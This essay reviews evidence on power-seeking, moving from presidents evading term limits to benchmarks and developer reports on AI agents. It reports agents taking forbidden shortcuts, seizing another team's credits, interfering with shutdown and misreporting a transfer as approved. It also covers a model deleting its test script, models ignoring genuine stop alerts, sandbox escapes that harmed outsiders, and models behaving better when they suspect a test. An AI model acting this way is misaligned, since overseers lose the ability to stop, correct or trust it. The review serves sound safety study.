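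The practice is still common. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026) reports that the current heads of state of at least 36 countries have changed term-limit rules or benefited from such changes. Over 85% of the presidents trying to extend their time in office govern countries that Freedom House, a research and advocacy group, rates Not Free. Cause and effect may run both ways, since weak institutions make overstaying easier and a leader who overstays can weaken them further.

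Norms and opportunities can also change quickly. The Africa Center's *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) reports that African presidents increasingly respected term limits between 2000 and 2015, but that the trend then reversed. By June 2024, the leaders of 14 African countries had held power for more than two terms after evading limits. Presidents' characters are unlikely to have changed so much in so short a time.

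When Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986, he blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power". Parliament removed the presidential term limit in 2005 and the age limit in 2017, and Museveni, now 81, is still in office. His values may have drifted over four decades, or he may never have meant what he said. The same uncertainty would apply to an accelerated person who promised to give up power later.

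These records are good evidence that many people in power will break the spirit of the rules to keep it, but much weaker evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. About two-thirds of the presidents who reached the end of their terms made no attempt to stay. The rest wanted more years in charge of one country. Staying on can still do terrible harm. In Burundi, security forces killed dozens of people protesting against Pierre Nkurunziza's third term in 2015. But none of these presidents could have taken permanent control over all of humanity, so we can't tell how many would have done so.

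### Who reaches power in the first place

Presidents are also an unusual group, because hardly anyone becomes president without wanting to. *The benefits of prosocial power motivation in leadership* cites research finding that a strong need for power predicts how far people advance in business and whether they reach upper management. We therefore can't treat rulers' behaviour as a guide to what most people would do in their place.

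The effect can be large. Suppose that 5% of people are hungry for power and that each of them is 20 times as likely as anyone else to become president. They would then make up just over half of presidents. If they, and only they, tried to stay past the end of their terms, about half of presidents would do so, even though 95% of the population would have left on time.

The experiment *Cheating at the Top* gave 141 participants the role of manager or assistant and measured how dominant their personalities were. Participants with more dominant personalities enjoyed being managers more, and dominance explained dishonesty more consistently than the assigned role did. Some of what looks like the corrupting effect of power may therefore come from the kind of people who seek it. A German study cited in Nautilus' *Why power brings out your true self* found that 76 prisoners convicted of serious white-collar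 crimes were more narcissistic than 150 managers who were not in prison, which suggests that people in powerful jobs differ a good deal from one another.

The most relevant evidence about an accelerated person depends on how that person was chosen. Experiments that assign power at random would be the better guide if a lottery picked the person, while evidence from rulers would be better if ambitious people competed for the chance. Hanson's emulations, mostly copies of the best few hundred humans, would fall between these cases, because employers would select for skill but ambitious people might be the most eager to be copied.

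Neither kind of evidence covers the timescales in the thought experiments. The longest-serving president on Grothe and Vaughan's list, Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, has been in office for 47 years. A mind running at a thousand times normal speed would experience 47 years in about 17 days. Obiang also aged at the same rate as his rivals and needed soldiers, officials and foreign trade throughout. No study has observed a person who could outlast or outthink everyone able to restrain them.

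The findings carry over to AI systems even less directly. A language model has no testosterone and has never had to win an election, and its developers can train it to respect limits on its power. It may have absorbed human attitudes to power from its training text, but studies of people can't show whether it has, or whether it would act on them.

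## Tests of power-seeking in AI systems

Researchers can restart an AI system many times, give it the same job under slightly different rules each time, and record every step it takes, which is impossible with a president in an election.

A test can measure a system's ability (what it can do) or its propensity (what it tends to do when it has a choice). Most drivers are able to run a red light at an empty crossing, but we can infer little from that about how many will. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) classifies as tests of ability several well-known demonstrations in which models disabled oversight or acquired computing resources after researchers had prompted or equipped them to do so. An agent needs such abilities to take power, but Thorstad's Goal Pursuit, the claim that it would in fact pursue power, is about propensity.

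Propensity is harder to measure, because the way a tester describes a situation can change what a model does in it. In some of the most alarming results, models resorted to extortion or leaked information in scenarios about fictional companies, but a model in such a scenario may just be playing the role the story seems to imply. Researchers also disagree about tests of resistance to shutdown. Some found high rates of sabotage during a simple maths exercise, while others attributed much of it to ambiguous instructions.

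### Shortcuts in ordinary office work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by giving agents dull, realistic jobs. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with its own files, tools and policy documents. Every job had an official route and a shortcut, and the instructions never pointed to the shortcut.

In one of the seven tasks, an agent had to stop a cloud service from running out of budget. It was allowed to scale services down and ask for more money, but it could also take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another task, it had to submit an analysis before the machine it was using went out of service. It could ask for an extension or interfere with the shutdown. Taking the credits resembled resource acquisition, and interfering with the shutdown resembled self-preservation, both of which are on Bostrom's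 list. Other shortcuts, such as submitting a job under someone else's account, were closer to ordinary rule-breaking.

Ten models did each task in eight versions, three times per version, for a total of 1,680 runs. After each run, a program checked the state of the files and services to determine whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on what the agent wrote about its motives. The researchers added two cases by hand.

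| Version of the task | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Standard, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Standard, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Standard, with critical stakes in existential terms | 3 | 1.4% |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
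| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. That average depends on the mix of versions, and it includes 18 runs in which the shortcut was allowed. When the official route was open and the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took it in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%.

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points over the standard version. In the threshold formula for takeover attempts, a blocked route lowers *C*, the value of the best cooperative option, because the agent can no longer finish the job by following the rules. Agents did not use the shortcut in 82% of the blocked runs, but some may have failed to find it or make it work rather than chosen to avoid it. The size of the increase also depends on how these tasks blocked the route.

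Whether the shortcut helped with the task mattered much more than dramatic language about the stakes, which had almost no effect. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 17 times if it helped and once if it didn't. This is the study's best evidence that agents take shortcuts because the shortcuts are useful.

The behaviour also varied widely across models and tasks. Two of Google's models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86 cases (66.3%), with rates of 17.3% and 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, and none of the other six models exceeded 6.5%. Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases. Ten models are too few to compare companies, but the variation counts somewhat against the view that power-seeking follows from intelligence alone, since GPT-5.5 could presumably see the same shortcuts as Gemini 3 Flash.

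With help from other language models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases and found that the agent had taken a shortcut to complete the task in 83 of them. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy, or another document that stated the limits, before breaking them. In one blocked version of the budget task, GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, GLM-5.1, both ended up 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

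Some agents also misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. Such statements could be lies or errors. The researchers did not conclude that the models were deliberately deceptive, and they did not find coherent plans against users' interests.

A small follow-up tested how easily the behaviour could change. The two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs on the three most affected tasks. The count fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers reminded the models to report obstacles, and it fell to the same level when the prompt stated the rule for that specific task or when the agents had an official way to record that they were stuck. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped taking shortcuts, while Gemini 3 Flash improved less.

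### Ten jobs on one server

The tasks in *Instrumental Choices* were short and separate. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) instead had each model administer a Linux server and do ten jobs in a row within one conversation, so it could remember earlier failures and keep anything it had set up. The researchers counted acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination as power-seeking if it went beyond what the job needed. For example, a model asked to create an account with limited access might also give itself permanent control of the server.

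The study tested seven models under four conditions, with ten runs in each, for a total of 2,800 jobs. A language model acting as judge flagged 51 jobs. Human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags, leaving 40 cases, or 1.4% of all jobs. After a statistical correction, the rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.56%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate and produced more than half of the 40 cases. No other model was above 1.6%.

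Even those few cases may overstate power-seeking. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming jobs and often started them before being asked. Azarm and colleagues thought that much of its score reflected confusion or invented instructions. A model that starts a job early by mistake has exceeded its instructions, but not to gain power.

The corrected rate could also be too low, because it assumes that the judge was right about all 2,749 jobs it passed as harmless, although the reviewers checked only a sample. If the judge had missed power-seeking in 1% of those jobs, there would be about 27 more cases, and the overall rate would rise from 1.4% to 2.4%.

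The researchers ran a positive control to check that their method could detect power-seeking. They explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges, expand its role and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge, also Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged all 40 of these runs, and human reviewers agreed. This shows that the judge can detect overt power-seeking, but not how well it would detect subtler behaviour in other models.

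Two of the four conditions threatened the model with termination if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests attached to its jobs. If models valued their own survival, this should have increased power-seeking. The judge flagged 2% of jobs in the baseline condition and 1% with the threat alone, which is too small a difference to mean much. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by going back to repair earlier jobs when its score fell below 70%, and it openly gave its reason. The researchers called this self-preservation, but an agent that only wanted a good score would have done the same.

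Difficulty affected power-seeking more than threats did. Models sought power in 8.7% of jobs that took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those they finished within five. Grok 4 Fast had no confirmed cases, but it gave up early on hard jobs and completed fewer than half of them, so its lack of persistence may explain its record as much as restraint does. A more capable version that kept trying would face more situations that could tempt it to seek power.

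Other problems were more common than power-seeking. After failing for 15 turns to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that tested its work. In some runs, the researchers sent an alert telling the model to abandon its job. The alert included a code that the model had been told in its original instructions to expect. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 rejected about 40%. A cautious employee might also doubt a sudden message from an unverified sender. But whatever the model's motive, it would not stop when its operator told it to.

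### What models write about power

Asking a model what it would do takes much less work than building a simulated workplace to test it in. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark used in two of this year's studies, contains 76 written scenarios about behaviours such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself and hiding from monitoring. The model being tested answers each scenario once, and a second model judges whether the answer proposes or endorses the behaviour.

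Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to the end of each scenario. It told the model either to put finishing its objective first and keep its ability to act, or to be transparent and accept being overridden. The table gives the share of answers that favoured power-seeking for different versions of the Chinese model Qwen3. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

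| Version of Qwen3 | With the instruction to protect its objective | With the instruction to accept oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, before instruction training | 65.91% | 23.53% |
| 4B, trained to follow instructions | 71.83% | 4.23% |
| 4B, trained for long reasoning | 81.69% | 9.86% |
| 30B, before instruction training | 60.00% | 25.35% |
| 30B, trained to follow instructions | 81.69% | 2.82% |
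| 30B, trained for long reasoning | 73.24% | 4.23% |

The larger instruction-trained model went from 81.69% to 2.82%. Hoscilowicz did not test the scenarios without an added instruction, so these figures show how far the model's answers can move but not its normal rate. The answers moved less in versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so much of the effect probably comes from that training.

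If Qwen3 had a strong final goal that power would help it achieve, we might expect some of that goal to survive the one-sentence instruction about transparency, just as a person's settled wish for power would survive reading it. The simplest interpretation is that Qwen3's apparent goals in these scenarios come mostly from the prompt. That makes it a poor stand-in for the accelerated person of the thought experiments, whose character stays much the same from day to day.

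Two other interpretations are possible. The model could have a stable goal of following its instructions, so that different instructions produce different answers. Or it could hide a goal and write what the reader wants to see. This second possibility seems far-fetched for a model of this size, but the benchmark cannot rule it out, because a model can write an agreeable answer without giving anything up. Hoscilowicz avoids claims about inner motives because the results allow these other interpretations.

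Instrumental convergence can also apply to a model that has no goals of its own. If a user gives it an ambitious goal and tells it to let nothing interfere, power will be useful for that goal too. Hoscilowicz points out that a model which is easy to steer towards safe behaviour is also easy for a malicious user to steer towards unsafe behaviour, especially if anyone can download and retrain it. The risk then depends heavily on who gives the instructions.

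The same benchmark can show how these answers change during training. Theorems about trained agents have to assume something about the goals that training produces, but *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) follows the training of a real model. It uses OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released saved copies from many stages of its training. In the last phase, the model earned reward for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as math and coding problems.

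At the start of the sequence, 25.0% of the model's answers favoured power-seeking. The share rose to 38.2% after training on preferred answers, peaked at 46.1% early in the reward phase, and then fell to 11.8% in the final model. This fall suggests that training for reward doesn't always make a model more inclined to seek power. The share for a larger version of the model also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

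The early peak is less certain than the later fall, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, not much better than tossing a coin, compared with 88% for the final model. The study also provides little evidence about training in which power would help. Control over other people's computers does not make a proof correct, so training on mathematics problems gives a model no reason to learn to seek it. Training an agent to run a business for a year could teach it to seek power.

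### Why a model takes a shortcut

When an agent takes credits from another team, at least three things could explain it. It may have worked out that the credits would help it finish the job, the means-end reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom described. It may be imitating human writing, which often depicts employees bending rules and machines resisting shutdown. Or training may have rewarded it so consistently for finishing tasks that it gives too little weight to everything else, a fault developers call over-eagerness.

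*Instrumental Choices* provides evidence against some forms of imitation but not others. The comparison between ordinary and existential stakes counts against agents acting out science fiction, which talk of existential stakes should have prompted more often but didn't. The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts counts against agents copying rule-breaking without regard to its purpose. Neither comparison counts against agents imitating a resourceful employee, who would also ignore a useless shortcut and try the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude role-play so deeply ingrained that it needs no prompt.

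A more direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one of them on text without stories or essays about machines seeking power. If the model trained on the filtered text took far fewer shortcuts in the same jobs, imitation would explain much of the behaviour. If both behaved alike, the usefulness of the shortcuts would be the better explanation. The test would be expensive, and people write about power so often that it would be hard to remove the subject completely.

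Over-eagerness involves means-end reasoning, so the two are hard to separate. An over-eager agent sees that a shortcut helps with its task and cares too little about the rule against it (a low *M* in the formula). It is more useful to distinguish an agent that wants to finish the assigned task from one that wants something for itself. Testers could give an agent a job that it can complete only by letting itself be switched off. An over-eager agent should accept this, while an agent that values survival for its own sake should hesitate. Testers could also check whether an agent gives back any extra access or money it gained once the job is done.

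The evidence so far favours over-eagerness as the explanation. Agents usually tried the official route first, took shortcuts mainly when that route failed, and linked the shortcut to their assigned task in nearly every case. In *SysAdmin*, misbehaviour increased the longer agents struggled. None of this shows convergence in Bostrom's sense. To test that, researchers would have to give agents widely different final goals and see whether they gathered the same kinds of power, and more of it than their tasks needed.

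Over-eagerness is only partly reassuring, since Russell's coffee robot is dangerous for the same reason. Such an agent is usually limited by having a small task that ends soon. An over-eager agent with a vast or open-ended task would have far more reason to gather and keep power.

### What developers have found

AI companies test their own models before release and monitor them afterwards. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published some of the most detailed results. It has a commercial interest in looking safe, but several of its findings are unflattering.

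The most serious case came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

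That is about one run in five, much higher than the rates in *Instrumental Choices* or *SysAdmin*. The comparison is rough, because the task was to break into a computer system and the usual safeguards were missing. But the incident involved real harm to outsiders, which neither benchmark could produce. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames this incident and three others partly on poor security. It also identifies two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

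Anthropic wrote in its risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, that this model too sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles to finishing its task. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. It found that this misbehaviour was aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal, and it found no long-term strategic deception. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly 10,000 cases in every hundred million responses, and the measured rate leaves out any misbehaviour that monitoring missed.

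In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated its risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic had tested the model in a sandbox that the company had weakened on purpose. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the low rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a critical review of Anthropic's published results.

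If the improvement is real, it is strong evidence that developers can change a model's propensity quickly. Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5, yet it went out of bounds about a thirteenth as often. If greater capability brought more power-seeking, we would expect it to have gone out of bounds more often.

### When a model suspects a test

The improvement might not be real, because Mythos 5.2 may have behaved well only when it thought someone was testing it. It voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its values and conduct, in 96% of cases.

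A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on that thought. In a separate audit, Anthropic examined the model's internal workings for cases where awareness of a test had shaped an important choice. It found them in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not say how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

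A rough calculation shows how much the answer matters. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying tendency as Mythos 5, going out of bounds 39% of the time, but behaves perfectly whenever awareness of a test shapes its choice. For the rate to fall to 3.1%, awareness would have to do this in 92% of scenarios:

0.39 × (1 − 0.92) ≈ 0.031

If it did so in only 43%, the rate would be about 22%, and most of the improvement would be real. Opus 5.5 had almost the same out-of-bounds rate with less awareness of being tested, which also suggests that most of the improvement is real. But the 43% comes from different scenarios, and the figure for a model that takes nearly every sandbox for a test could be much closer to 92%. Testers could find out by reducing the model's suspicion, or suppressing it inside the network, and checking whether the out-of-bounds rate rises.

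In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that the model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs, and just one of those runs involved a shortcut. The count may be low because the jobs were so ordinary, or because the models did not write their suspicions down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that the limits of its own assessment include the possibilities that test awareness is more common than it seems and that propensities change suddenly as models grow.

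When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behavior is weaker evidence than its bad behavior. A model that breaks the rules when it thinks someone is watching would probably break them in private too, but if it follows them, we learn little about what it would do with a real opportunity. The same problem arises with a person who behaves well while waiting for a better chance of success, but AI developers can sometimes inspect a model's reasoning. AISI warns that this advantage is shrinking because several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

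### How far to trust the tests

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that might lead developers to lose control of an AI system, including self-preservation, strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory.

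They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence points towards the danger but has serious flaws. The phrase is not an estimate of how likely loss of control is. No study was sound enough to support a stronger judgement that a dangerous property was present, and none did well on whether its results would apply in the real world.

| Property | Rating |
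|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting flawed rewards | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | Speculative, because two studies disagree |
| Awareness of its own situation | Weakly implausible |

Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but Uuk and colleagues thought the models might have been following patterns suggested by the artificial prompts. They had chosen the studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, yet the evidence still rated no higher than weak.

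The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and its last rating, on situational awareness, already looks out of date. The best study at the time was evidence against situational awareness, but AISI found that a 2026 model considered whether it was being tested in nearly every case. The other ratings could also prove too high or too low for newer systems.

Uuk and colleagues also caution that weak evidence of danger doesn't show that AI systems are safe, since the theoretical arguments concern systems more capable than any in the 19 studies. Better experiments could remove some of the flaws they found, but perhaps not the most important one. Researchers could learn how a system would behave with a real chance to take power only by giving it that chance, which no responsible researcher would do.
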